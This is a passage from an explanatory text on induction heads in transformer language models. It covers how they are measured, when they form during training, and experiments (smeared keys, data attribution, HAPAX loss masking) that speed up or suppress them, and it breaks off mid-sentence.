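Reading the mechanism directly from the weights is practical only in small models without MLPs. For larger models, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

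Random tokens matter because in ordinary text a head can find the right token without induction. It might attend from "Mrs" to an earlier "Dursley" simply because surnames follow titles. In a random sequence, no token is more likely than any other to come next, so the second half can be predicted only from the first.

To compute the prefix-matching score, take *n* random tokens and repeat them once. Write α(*i*, *j*) for the attention that the head pays from position *i* to position *j*. Then

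prefix-matching score = (1/*n*) Σ α(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1), summed from *i* = *n* + 1 to 2*n*

Each token in the second half first appeared *n* positions earlier, so the token that followed it then is *n* − 1 positions back. Aoyama and colleagues use 50 random tokens when the model's context is long enough. A perfect head would score 1, while one that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.014.

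A head could attend to the right token without copying it, so researchers also measure copying. The copying score reflects how strongly a head promotes the tokens it attends to. A related measure, logit attribution, multiplies the head's output by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, which gives the head's direct contribution to the logit of each possible next token. Aoyama and colleagues compare the positive contribution to the correct token with the contributions to the other tokens in the sequence. In their models, this measure correlated closely with the prefix-matching score. Logit attribution excludes the head's effects through later layers, so it can understate the importance of a head whose output needs further processing.

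These scores form a continuum with no sharp line between induction heads and other heads, although some heads clearly score far above chance. Olsson and colleagues found that the scores agreed well with weight-based measures in small attention-only models. Induction heads are in the last layer of those small models, but mostly in the first half of the largest models.

The behavioural definition also works on models that other organisations trained. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, used it to find probable induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. When he repeated the Harry Potter paragraph, one head in the largest GPT-2 model attended from almost every token in the second copy to the token that followed the same word or word fragment in the first copy.

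### How much the simple account explains

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested the two-head account by replacing heads' real attention with idealised versions. Adam Scherlis, one of the researchers, reported the results in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood had trained two-layer attention-only transformers and found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each.

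The researchers removed a head and measured how much the loss rose, then restored the head with idealised attention and measured how much of that rise this reversed. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token reversed 99% of the rise. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches reversed about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens, [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], reversed a further 10%.

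The previous-token head thus does almost exactly what its name suggests. The one-sentence rule for the induction head captures most of what the head's attention contributes to the model's performance, but it still misses about a quarter when extended to longer matches. It makes sense that longer matches help, because two matching tokens are better evidence than one that the text is repeating.

Redwood also ran a more demanding test, described in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Causal scrubbing replaces every part of a computation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with the result of running that part on a different text. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements shouldn't matter. The researchers studied two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, using texts that ended in tokens that induction tends to help predict. The model's loss on these was 0.160, and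 rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text.

In the standard account, the induction heads' queries and values come straight from the tokens, and their keys come only from the previous-token head. With all three restrictions, the model recovered just 35% of the difference. The researchers then let the heads use more information, one step at a time.

| Information available to the induction heads | Restricting queries only | Restricting keys only | Restricting values only | Restricting all three |
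|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Outputs of all first-layer heads, using their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Allowance for first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account did worst on the queries. In practice, where an induction head attends depends on earlier tokens as well as the current one, and the information about the current token has already passed through several first-layer heads. Before publishing, the Redwood researchers asked some of the induction-head paper's authors to guess the result for the standard account. The guesses were roughly right, so those authors seem to have regarded the account as a simplification all along.

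The 35% is consistent with the 65% in the earlier replication. Scherlis and his colleagues replaced the induction head's finished attention pattern, whereas scrubbing tests how the head forms that pattern and what it copies. Scrubbing also feeds in information from the wrong text, which may mislead the head. I take the two results to mean that the simple rule is a good summary of what these heads do but a rather incomplete account of how they do it.

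A correction by Elhage and colleagues supports this. Their original diagram showed the induction heads in their two-layer model reading from a single previous-token head. After fixing a bug in their code, they found that two of the induction heads also depended on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### A different mechanism in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 sometimes implements the same rule using token positions. In the sequence C A B D A, an earlier head attends from the final A to the previous A and copies the previous A's position, 2, into the final A's representation. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 3, which holds B.

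In GPT-2, the earlier head's output can feed into the induction head's query instead of its key, because the model adds information about each token's position to the residual stream, where heads can copy it. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained handle position differently, so they can't use this mechanism.

Both mechanisms would get a high prefix-matching score, because the score measures only where a head attends, not how it finds that position. To show that a particular circuit has formed in a model, researchers therefore need to examine the earlier heads as well.

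### Looser matching

Some induction heads go beyond literal repetition and also match things that are only similar, which makes induction heads a candidate explanation for in-context learning more generally. Olsson and colleagues write this pattern as [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B.

This is plausible because the query-key circuit compares vectors, and related words tend to have similar vectors. In the worked example, if the stored predecessor were a word closely related to A and scored 3.2 instead of 4, position 3 would still get about 86% of the attention. In Redwood's small models, the induction heads' output-value circuit also did some fuzzy matching, promoting words similar in meaning to the one it copied.

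One example from Olsson and colleagues is a head that helps with translation in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attends from each word to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, moving back and forth where the word order differs. On random tokens its prefix-matching score is 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20. The researchers suspect that later layers have to process its output before it becomes a word in the right language.

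Another head handles a small classification task. Each line of the prompt has two words and a number, which is 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. For "January bird", the head attends mainly to "April fish", which fits the same template, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to lines with the matching template, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it had ignored the templates. The head also scores highly on random tokens, with 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying.

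Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same head can do both literal copying and more abstract matching because copying may be a special case of a more general operation, just as translating English into English would be a special case of translation. Alternatively, the head may always do the same thing, and match more abstractly when earlier layers supply more abstract representations, such as one in which an English word and its French equivalent are similar.

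They couldn't test either explanation by working out the heads' circuits, because the model has MLPs and nobody had a good method for analysing circuits that run through them. They also picked these heads as illustrations and describe the examples as anecdotal. A head that attends to the right French word may still contribute little to the translation, and attention patterns alone can't show how much it contributes.

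## What changes during training when induction heads form

The induction heads described so far came mostly from fully trained models. To find out what else changes when such heads form, Olsson and colleagues measured language models repeatedly during training. They studied 34 transformers, each trained once. Twelve are small, with one to six layers, and half of these have no MLPs. Another twelve have the same designs but were trained only on internet books. Six are larger, ranging from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40. The other four were used in an experiment on the architecture.

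The researchers trained each small model on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, roughly one every 50 million tokens. They had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each larger model, most taken after twice as many training steps as the one before.

At every checkpoint, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" recorded the model's loss on each token of the same 10,000 passages, each 512 tokens long. It also calculated the model's in-context learning score and each head's prefix-matching score.

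### Four changes in the same stretch of training

In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score starts below 0.15 nats, climbs to about 0.4 within a narrow window of training, and stays there. The probability the model assigns to the correct token goes from at most 16% higher at position 500 than at position 50 to about 50% higher. Olsson and colleagues found this surprising, because most things in machine learning improve gradually with training and with model size.

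In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rise abruptly, which means that induction heads are forming.

The training loss normally falls along a convex curve, so each further billion tokens improves it less than the last. During the window it falls faster than it did just before, which makes a small bump in the curve. The researchers say this is the only place in training where the curve isn't convex, although one of their six-layer models also has a spike in its loss that they can't explain. A bump in the overall loss suggests a widespread change, because the loss averages over so many kinds of prediction.

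The fourth change is in the pattern of individual predictions. The researchers recorded each checkpoint's loss on one token from each of the 10,000 passages. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the two directions in which these lists of 10,000 losses vary most. Plotting a model's checkpoints along these two directions shows its path through training. Each model's path turns sharply during the window, which means that the model starts to improve on a different mix of tokens.

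One-layer models, which can't easily form induction heads, show none of these changes.

The researchers chose the window where the in-context learning score rises fastest, not to fit the other three changes. But that score, the loss bump and the turn in the path all come from the model's losses on text, so better predictions late in a passage could affect all three. The prefix-matching score is the only one of the four measured independently of those losses, so it matters most that it changes at the same time as the in-context learning score.

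### Two dates for the window

In their main argument, Olsson and colleagues place the formation of induction heads at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through a large model's training. In their technical details, they place the change in the small models at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. They don't explain the difference, and coarse measurement can't account for it in models with a checkpoint every 50 million tokens.

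The dates matter because the training schedule could also have caused the change. The researchers raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, over the first 1.5 billion tokens. At about 5 billion tokens they reduced weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. A change that begins at 1 billion tokens overlaps with the rise in the learning rate, as they acknowledge in the technical details, and one that lasts until 5 billion ends at about the point where they reduced weight decay. In their main argument, however, they say that the window matches no scheduled change.

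A better reason to reject this explanation is that the one-layer models were trained on the same schedule and showed no comparable change. The schedule alone therefore can't produce the change, though it could still affect the timing.

The number of training tokens a language model sees before induction heads form varies between models. Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work that found them forming anywhere between 64 million and 2 billion tokens, and the timing depends on batch size and context length.

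### Which predictions improve and which get worse

If induction heads cause the change, the model's predictions should improve where text repeats and get worse where text seems about to repeat but doesn't. To test this, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token of the Harry Potter passage at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the changes in loss involved tokens that occur more than once.

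One of the large improvements is on "leys", the last of the four tokens in " The Dursleys". The phrase appears several times in the passage, and after the change the model can complete it from an earlier occurrence. Prediction gets worse at the first "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" has appeared twice by then, both times followed by "Dursley", so after the change the model predicts the " D" of "Dursley" and its loss on the correct token rises.

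The mistake is stronger evidence than the improvement, because many kinds of learning could help a model finish a name. A model that had only learned more English would have no obvious reason to get worse at "Mrs Potter", but the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] predicts that error. The researchers saw similar changes in all their models, but they describe the passage as a single anecdote chosen to give readers an intuition.

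### The same score at every size

After induction heads form, the in-context learning score is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters. This is odd, because large models are much better at picking up a task from a prompt.

To check whether their choice of positions was responsible, Olsson and colleagues recalculated the score for the larger models using the last token of an 8,192-token context and a range of earlier positions. The models differed only slightly, whichever positions were compared.

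Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain their whole advantage very early in the context, most of it within the first ten tokens. After that, the loss falls by roughly the same amount in every model. Suppose that between positions 50 and 500 a small model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 and a large model's from 2.2 to 1.8. Both get a score of 0.4, but the large model has removed 18% of its remaining loss and the small one only 13%. The large model had also already made the easy gains, so its 0.4 nats were probably harder to achieve. The researchers say it is still a mystery why these effects should balance so exactly.

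In-context learning may keep developing after the window even though the score stays constant. The loss at position 50 keeps falling as training goes on, so the loss at position 500 must be falling too, and new mechanisms may be responsible.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares three kinds of model with 3 billion parameters: an ordinary one, one that gains layers during training, and one that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly. The in-context learning score declined in all three because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones. Few-shot performance rose while the score fell, so the score is evidently a poor guide to few-shot ability in a well-trained model.

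### Could the measure have produced the jump?

Exact-match scoring made GPT-3's gains in arithmetic look sudden, but the in-context learning score has no all-or-nothing threshold. Doubling the probability of the right token always lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, whether it starts at 0.001 or 0.4, so the score can't make a steady improvement look like a jump in the same way.

The prefix-matching score is also continuous, but softmax makes it respond unevenly to changes in the pre-softmax scores. In the earlier example with 499 competing positions, roughly doubling the match's pre-softmax score raised its attention from about 10% to 93%. Attention could therefore rise steeply even if the pre-softmax score grew at a constant rate. A steep rise in attention is still a real change in what the model computes, because softmax is part of the model and the model copies tokens in proportion to the attention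 weights.

Aoyama and colleagues compared continuous and threshold measures directly. They trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and tested its checkpoints on repeated random tokens. Two of their measures, the prefix-matching score and logit attribution, describe individual heads. The other two describe how often the whole model's top prediction is right and the average rank it gives the right token among the 50,257 in its vocabulary.

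All four measures changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the others. This makes sense because accuracy stays at zero even if the right token moves from last place to second. In this case, the choice of measure slightly affects when the jump seems to happen, but all four show it.

The choice of tokens 50 and 500 has more influence. Olsson and colleagues also plotted how quickly the loss falls at each position in the context, for every checkpoint. Before the window, the loss falls over roughly the first 50 tokens and then mostly levels off, while after the window it keeps falling well beyond that. The jump therefore doesn't depend on those two exact positions, but a score that compared tokens 5 and 50 would probably have shown a good deal of in-context learning before the window, and a smaller jump.

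### Linear and logarithmic time

How abrupt a change looks also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. For example, a score might start at zero and rise smoothly toward 0.4, closing the same fraction of the remaining gap with every billion tokens. On a linear axis, the score rises fastest at the beginning and then levels off. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve looks like a transition because it is flat, then rises, then flattens again.

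Olsson and colleagues plot most results for their larger models on a logarithmic axis, so an S-shaped curve there is weak evidence of a jump. The small models give stronger evidence, because the rise is still abrupt even though their checkpoints are evenly spaced, with 40 or 50 of them inside the phase change window.

The reported numbers also fit a jump better than a smooth approach. A score following a smooth approach that reached 0.15 at 2.5 billion tokens would be only about 0.24 at 5 billion. If the window instead ran from 1 billion to 3 billion tokens, that score would rise from 0.15 to about 0.30. The measured score reaches about 0.4 by the end of the window.

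The speed of learning also changes in this window. The researchers measured how fast each model's loss falls against the logarithm of training time, and found that the order of model sizes by this rate reversed around the phase change. They list the reversal as unexplained.

### What the timing can't settle

In the larger models, the evidence that induction heads and in-context learning arrive together comes from very few checkpoints. Training step 2,048 corresponds to about 2.1 billion tokens, and in most of these models the next checkpoint is at about 4.3 billion. That leaves one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or two between 1 and 3 billion. Induction heads and in-context learning could arrive a billion tokens apart and still seem simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a coincidence among only 15 points in time is weaker evidence.

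"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that the formation of induction heads and the sharp improvement in in-context learning are very unlikely to coincide in so many models by chance. That is reasonable, but the models aren't independent tests. All the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text would have reached them all at the same point. The small models trained only on books went through the same change, so such a stretch is unlikely to be the cause.

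The use of only one run per model is also less of a concern than it was in 2022, because Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their training configurations with two more random seeds each. Within each configuration, the induction heads formed at nearly the same point in training.

A shared cause is harder to rule out. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the window may be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads would then be one result among several, and other combinations of heads could account for part of the improvement. Comparison with the one-layer models can't settle this, because they have no second layer and so would lack all of these mechanisms.

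In a two-layer model without MLPs, the only alternative to induction heads that the researchers can think of is simple copying heads, and one-layer models have those without showing the large improvement in in-context learning. The largest model has 1,600 heads, compared with 24 in a small two-layer model, so many more combinations of heads could form unnoticed.

More than 75% of the final in-context learning score appears during the window. The researchers describe crediting all of this to induction heads as naive. Timing can't justify it, because the figure would include the effect of anything else that formed in the same period. They rate this line of evidence as medium in strength and correlational for both small and large models. They also consider it better evidence about the end of the window than about the end of training, since much could change in between while the score stays constant.

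### Induction heads in three public models

Researchers can also date each head's formation separately, without using the in-context learning score. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) defines the start of a head's formation as the checkpoint where its induction score rises above a noise level of about 0.1, and the end as the point where the score settles at 0.4 to 0.5. This method doesn't assume that all the heads form together, or that they form at the same time as in-context learning.

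*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) applied a similar approach to three larger public models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu gave each model a sequence of random tokens ending in a token A that had appeared earlier, followed by a token B. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as uniform attention would.

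| Model | Total training tokens | Last checkpoint with fewer than three induction heads | First checkpoint with at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.3 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 10 billion tokens | 23 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | none available | 20 billion tokens |

The last column gives upper limits because Xu examined at most ten checkpoints per model and OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens. A separate check narrows the range for Pythia. After 1,000 training steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, its best head already attended to the right token 125 times as strongly as the baseline, so at least one induction head had formed by then. This is consistent with the earlier of the two windows that Olsson and colleagues give.

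Xu didn't track the in-context learning score or few-shot accuracy, so the study can't show how far induction heads precede in-context learning. The leads it reports concern other things.

The outputs of induction heads change before the heads start matching tokens. Xu measured this change with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a head's outputs vary in. For the head that became Pythia's strongest induction head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. At 0.54 billion tokens, the head showed no preference for attending to the right token, and at 1.1 billion its preference was still only about four times the baseline. But the participation ratio also rises early in other kinds of heads, so it can't identify a future induction head. It is a much less specific measure of progress than those Nanda and colleagues used for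 modular addition, which tracked a particular algorithm.

Induction heads also form before attention sinks become common. Sinks are heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. They made up half of all heads by 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE. These are about 11 and 21 times as many tokens, respectively, as the models needed to reach three induction heads, so this large reorganisation of attention is clearly separate from the formation of induction heads.

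Other changes are harder to separate from the formation of induction heads. In Pythia and OLMoE, heads that attend to the previous token and heads that attend to the current token had both become common by the first checkpoint with three induction heads. Because the checkpoints are so far apart, Xu's results are compatible with a shared cause for all three types of head.

### Early induction heads that later drop out

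The induction heads that form first are often not the ones in the finished model. Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the end of training. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE.

In OLMo, the figure is low only because new heads joined, and none dropped out. In the other two models, strong heads weakened. OLMoE's two best early heads attended to the right token 165 and 156 times as strongly as the baseline, but ended at 3 and 1 times the baseline. Another of its heads rose from 25 to 165 times the baseline.

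Xu tested whether heads that lose the attention pattern of an induction head still contribute to induction, by removing groups of heads and measuring how often the model's top prediction was right on the random-token test. In Pythia, removing the heads that would later lose the pattern lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed, but did not lower it at the end of training. By then, these heads had become attention sinks and no longer contributed to induction.

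In OLMoE, removing the faded heads at the end of training still lowered performance by 4 points. The two strongest had switched to attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. Xu argues that they had taken on a different role within the same circuit, because finding the earlier occurrence is a step in induction. A third head supports this. It had attended to earlier occurrences all along and never qualified as an induction head, but removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

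These removals show that such heads contribute, but not how. The GPT-2 variant needs a head that attends to the earlier occurrence, while the standard two-head mechanism doesn't. Xu didn't establish which mechanism OLMoE uses.

Xu concludes that the ability to do induction stays stable while the heads that perform it change. The attention patterns support this better than the accuracy figures do. If removing some heads early on lowered accuracy by about 10 points, accuracy must have been at least 10% at that stage, but it was only about 4 to 5% at the end. On this test, Pythia and OLMoE got worse at induction. That may not hurt them on ordinary text, where copying blindly leads to mistakes like the one at "Mrs Potter".

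Each of the three models also comes from a single training run, and Xu expects that different heads would fade or join in another run. But if such turnover is common, removing induction heads from a finished model mostly tests heads other than those that formed during the phase change.

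## Experiments that move or block the formation of induction heads

Timing alone can't rule out a shared cause for induction heads and the jump in the in-context learning score. Watching more training runs wouldn't help, because the shared cause would be present in all of them. Olsson and colleagues compare their timing evidence to an observational study, which is less convincing than an experiment that changes one thing and measures the effect on another.

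Researchers can intervene in two directions. If they make induction heads form sooner, or in a model that otherwise couldn't form them, they can see whether the heads are enough to bring on the ability. If they suppress the heads, they can see whether the ability needs them. Both tests depend on how specific the intervention is, since a change that affects induction heads usually affects other parts of the model too. (A more precise method, which Singh and colleagues used in small models, is to hold part of the circuit fixed while the rest trains.)

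### Smeared keys

A head in a one-layer model can't look for the token that followed an earlier A, because the key at each position reflects only the token there. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to remove this obstacle. They gave each head *h* one extra trainable number, α^*h*, and replaced its key at position *j* with a mixture of two keys:

new key at *j* = σ(α^*h*) *k*(*j*) + (1 − σ(α^*h*)) *k*(*j* − 1)

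Here *k*(*j*) is the ordinary key at position *j*, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first token's key stays the same. A head that doesn't need the previous token can learn a σ(α) close to 1, which leaves its keys almost unchanged.

In the earlier example sequence, C A B D A, suppose the query for A scores *m* against the key for A and 0 against any other key. Position 3 holds B, but its smeared key is partly the key for A, so it scores (1 − σ)*m*. The positions that hold A score σ*m*. If the head learns a σ below one half, it attends most to position 3. The values aren't smeared, so this single head copies B, which normally takes two heads in two layers.

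Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction. The in-context learning score rose in one-layer models, where it previously hadn't, and it rose earlier in models with two or more layers.

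This is much better evidence than the contrast between ordinary one-layer and two-layer models, which differ in many ways. A one-layer model with smeared keys still has only one layer, so its improvement can't come from combining heads across layers. But smeared keys let every head take the previous token into account, which could help with more than induction, such as responding to a two-word phrase like "New York". The experiment shows that easier matching on the previous token is enough to produce the rise, and induction is the most obvious use of such matching.

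Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence from changing the architecture as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where the change makes less difference. The experiment doesn't show that large models rely only on induction heads for in-context learning. They describe induction heads as the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and say that larger models could easily have other mechanisms or switch mechanisms later in training.

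### Training samples that promote induction heads

Researchers can also keep the architecture fixed and change the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a trained model would differ if one training sample had counted slightly more. The influence of a sample *z* on an induction head is

influence(*z*) = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

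*L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the sample, and *f* measures how strongly the head promotes the token it should copy in repeated random text. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which changing the head's weights raises a quantity fastest. Training on *z* moves the weights roughly along −∇*L*(*z*), and *H*⁻¹ adjusts that step for the curvature of the loss. The product with ∇*f* estimates whether the step makes the head better at copying.

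The researchers retrained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and saved checkpoints much more often than in the public versions. In the smallest model, they scored the influence of all 1,024,000 samples from the 1,000 training steps in which its main induction head forms, and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. They then trained the model again, either inserting extra copies of these samples shortly before that period or ignoring their gradients when they came up.

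The most influential samples were highly repetitive and included XML and LaTeX files, computer code, database records, and gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". Adding copies of these samples made the heads form sooner, and removing the samples delayed or weakened the heads. Adding or removing the same number of random samples made little difference.

To test whether any repetition would work as well, the researchers built a comparison set with the same repeated two-token and three-token sequences, and matched it for subject area and entropy, a measure of how varied the text is. The samples selected by influence still had the largest effect, so counting repeated phrases doesn't fully predict which text helps.

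The structure of the samples seems to matter more than their content. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to extract templates from the smallest model's 2,000 most influential samples and to write programs that generated new text from those templates. Inserting this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the training interval by 10 to 16% in the four models. For the 160-million-parameter model, templates from the smallest model worked better than templates from its own influential samples.

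### Induction heads develop on 5% of the data

The influential samples affect when the heads form more than whether they form, since the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without them. These samples were also spread evenly through training, so the sudden rise in induction scores doesn't coincide with a concentration of them. Influential samples from earlier or later in training also worked when the researchers swapped them in.

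They then ignored the gradients of a random 95% of the samples in the window, and the induction score still rose. This is less surprising given that each training step uses 1,024 samples, so the remaining 5% is still about 51 samples, or roughly 100,000 tokens of ordinary text with plenty of repetition. But the result does rule out the idea that induction heads depend on a few special documents.

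*Mechanistic Data Attribution* explains these findings by proposing that the transition happens by itself once the model has seen enough tokens, and that influential samples make it happen sooner. The 95% experiment doesn't fit this explanation well. If progress depended only on the number of tokens, ignoring 95% of them should slow it about twentyfold. The number of weight updates, which didn't change, may matter more.

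To see whether in-context learning also changed, the researchers compared the loss at the 500th token of Wikipedia articles with the average loss over the first 50 tokens. Olsson and colleagues used the loss at the 50th token alone instead of that average, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable. In-context learning improved when induction heads formed faster and got worse when the researchers suppressed them.

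The paper calls this direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, but acknowledges that there may be hidden confounders. The researchers chose the samples for their effect on one head's weights, but training on a sample updates every weight in the model. One possible confounder is therefore that repetitive text strengthens induction heads and, separately, other ways of using repetition. The experiment shows that the same data promote both induction heads and in-context learning. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the two appearing at the same time, but weaker than evidence from changing the head alone.

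Targeting one head was hard in the largest of the four models, which has 160 million parameters. Some of its heads weakened considerably while others strengthened, apparently to compensate. In the smallest model, all the heads mostly changed in the same direction.

### HAPAX: training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried to suppress induction throughout training. Their method, HAPAX (from *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text), drops the loss on every token that a model could predict by exact copying, which means any token that has already appeared right after the same preceding token. These tokens remain in the model's input.

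This rule removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. In the Harry Potter passage, for example, HAPAX would not reward a model for completing "Dursley" a second time. It would still penalize the model for predicting "Dursley" at the first "Mrs Potter", because that pair of words is new. Because HAPAX stops rewarding successful copying but still penalizes failed copying, it actively discourages induction.

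The main comparison is between two models with 1 billion parameters, one trained normally and one with HAPAX, which otherwise followed the Pythia recipe.

The HAPAX model was much worse at copying than the ordinary model. The researchers gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether it predicted the last one. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's. It also did worse on most tasks whose answer is in the prompt. When asked to pick the first of five words, the ordinary model was right 95.6% of the time and the HAPAX model 17.1%.

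Dropping a third of the training signal might harm any ability, so the researchers trained a control model that ignored the same number of tokens in each text, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model copied random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. HAPAX's poor copying therefore results from which tokens it ignored.

The HAPAX model had fewer and weaker induction heads than the ordinary model. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, and scores rose suddenly early in training. Only one head in the HAPAX model passed 0.8, and it took about 1,800 steps to develop. Many of its other prefix-matching heads didn't copy. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

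Some prefix matching may remain partly because previous-token heads are useful for other things, such as recognising words that span several tokens. When Şahin and colleagues fed the output of a layer with such a head into a randomly initialised model, the highest prefix-matching score in its later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some untrained heads evidently have a tendency towards induction as soon as information about the previous token is available.

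Performance held up much better on **abstractive tasks**, whose answers the model has to produce rather than find in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". The researchers tested 34 such tasks with five worked examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can score by copying it. The researchers therefore also ran each task with examples that never included the right answer.

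| Type of task | Ordinary model, usual prompts | HAPAX, usual prompts | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
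| Classifying passages and answering questions (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

With the usual prompts, the two models had nearly the same average score, but HAPAX did far worse at classification, where it is sensible to copy a label from the examples. Excluding the correct answer from the examples reverses the result, but that test can be unfair to the ordinary model. If a task has only two labels, all five examples then carry the wrong one, which will mislead a model that uses them.

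The language tasks avoid this problem because excluding the answer hardly changes their scores. HAPAX did better on them, so at least this kind of few-shot learning still works when copying is greatly reduced. Two models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. Under the usual prompts, the ordinary model averaged 23.0% and HAPAX averaged 25.2%.

### What HAPAX does to the in-context learning score

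The in-context learning score collapsed under HAPAX. In two further pairs of runs, with different random seeds and hardware, the score reached about 0.45 nats in the ordinary models after 1,600 steps. In the HAPAX models it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th.

In both kinds of model, accuracy on the abstractive tasks, with the answer excluded, stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose. So even in ordinary training, the jump in the in-context learning score came well before this kind of few-shot ability. Models without the jump improved at about the same time, so the jump doesn't seem to be a necessary step towards this ability.

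Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the score using only texts in which copying couldn't correctly predict either of the two tokens. On these texts, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump. This suggests that the jump mostly reflects copying, but the selection exaggerates copying's role because it excludes every case where copying succeeds and keeps those where it fails. New copying errors could therefore cancel out other improvements.

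A stricter version of HAPAX also dropped the loss on tokens that a model could predict by copying something similar, such as the same word without its leading space. This removed 52.5% of the training tokens from the loss, and the average on abstractive tasks with the usual prompts fell to 10.9%, about half the ordinary model's. The researchers point out that such heavy masking probably removes useful training signal unrelated to copying. But Olsson and colleagues suspect that induction heads use this looser matching for abstract tasks, so the fall could also mean that some abstractive ability depends on it. The scores for translating words still rose, to 7.9%.

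### Models find other ways to copy

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried and failed to block induction heads more directly. They first added a penalty for the induction attention pattern on random text. The model learned to avoid the pattern there but continued to copy in natural text. When they applied the penalty to the training text itself, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still copied by attending to a neighbouring position instead.

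Researchers also reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way had about three times as many strong prefix-matching heads as one trained normally.

Training seems to produce some mechanism for copying as long as copying reduces the loss. These results also show that a model with a low prefix-matching score may still be able to copy. Complete suppression of induction may be possible in very small models. Şahin and colleagues cite work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who prevented induction from forming in a model with 3 million parameters by changing how much each token counts in training.

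### More practice at copying

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, extra practice at induction might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They trained each size on four mixtures of data:

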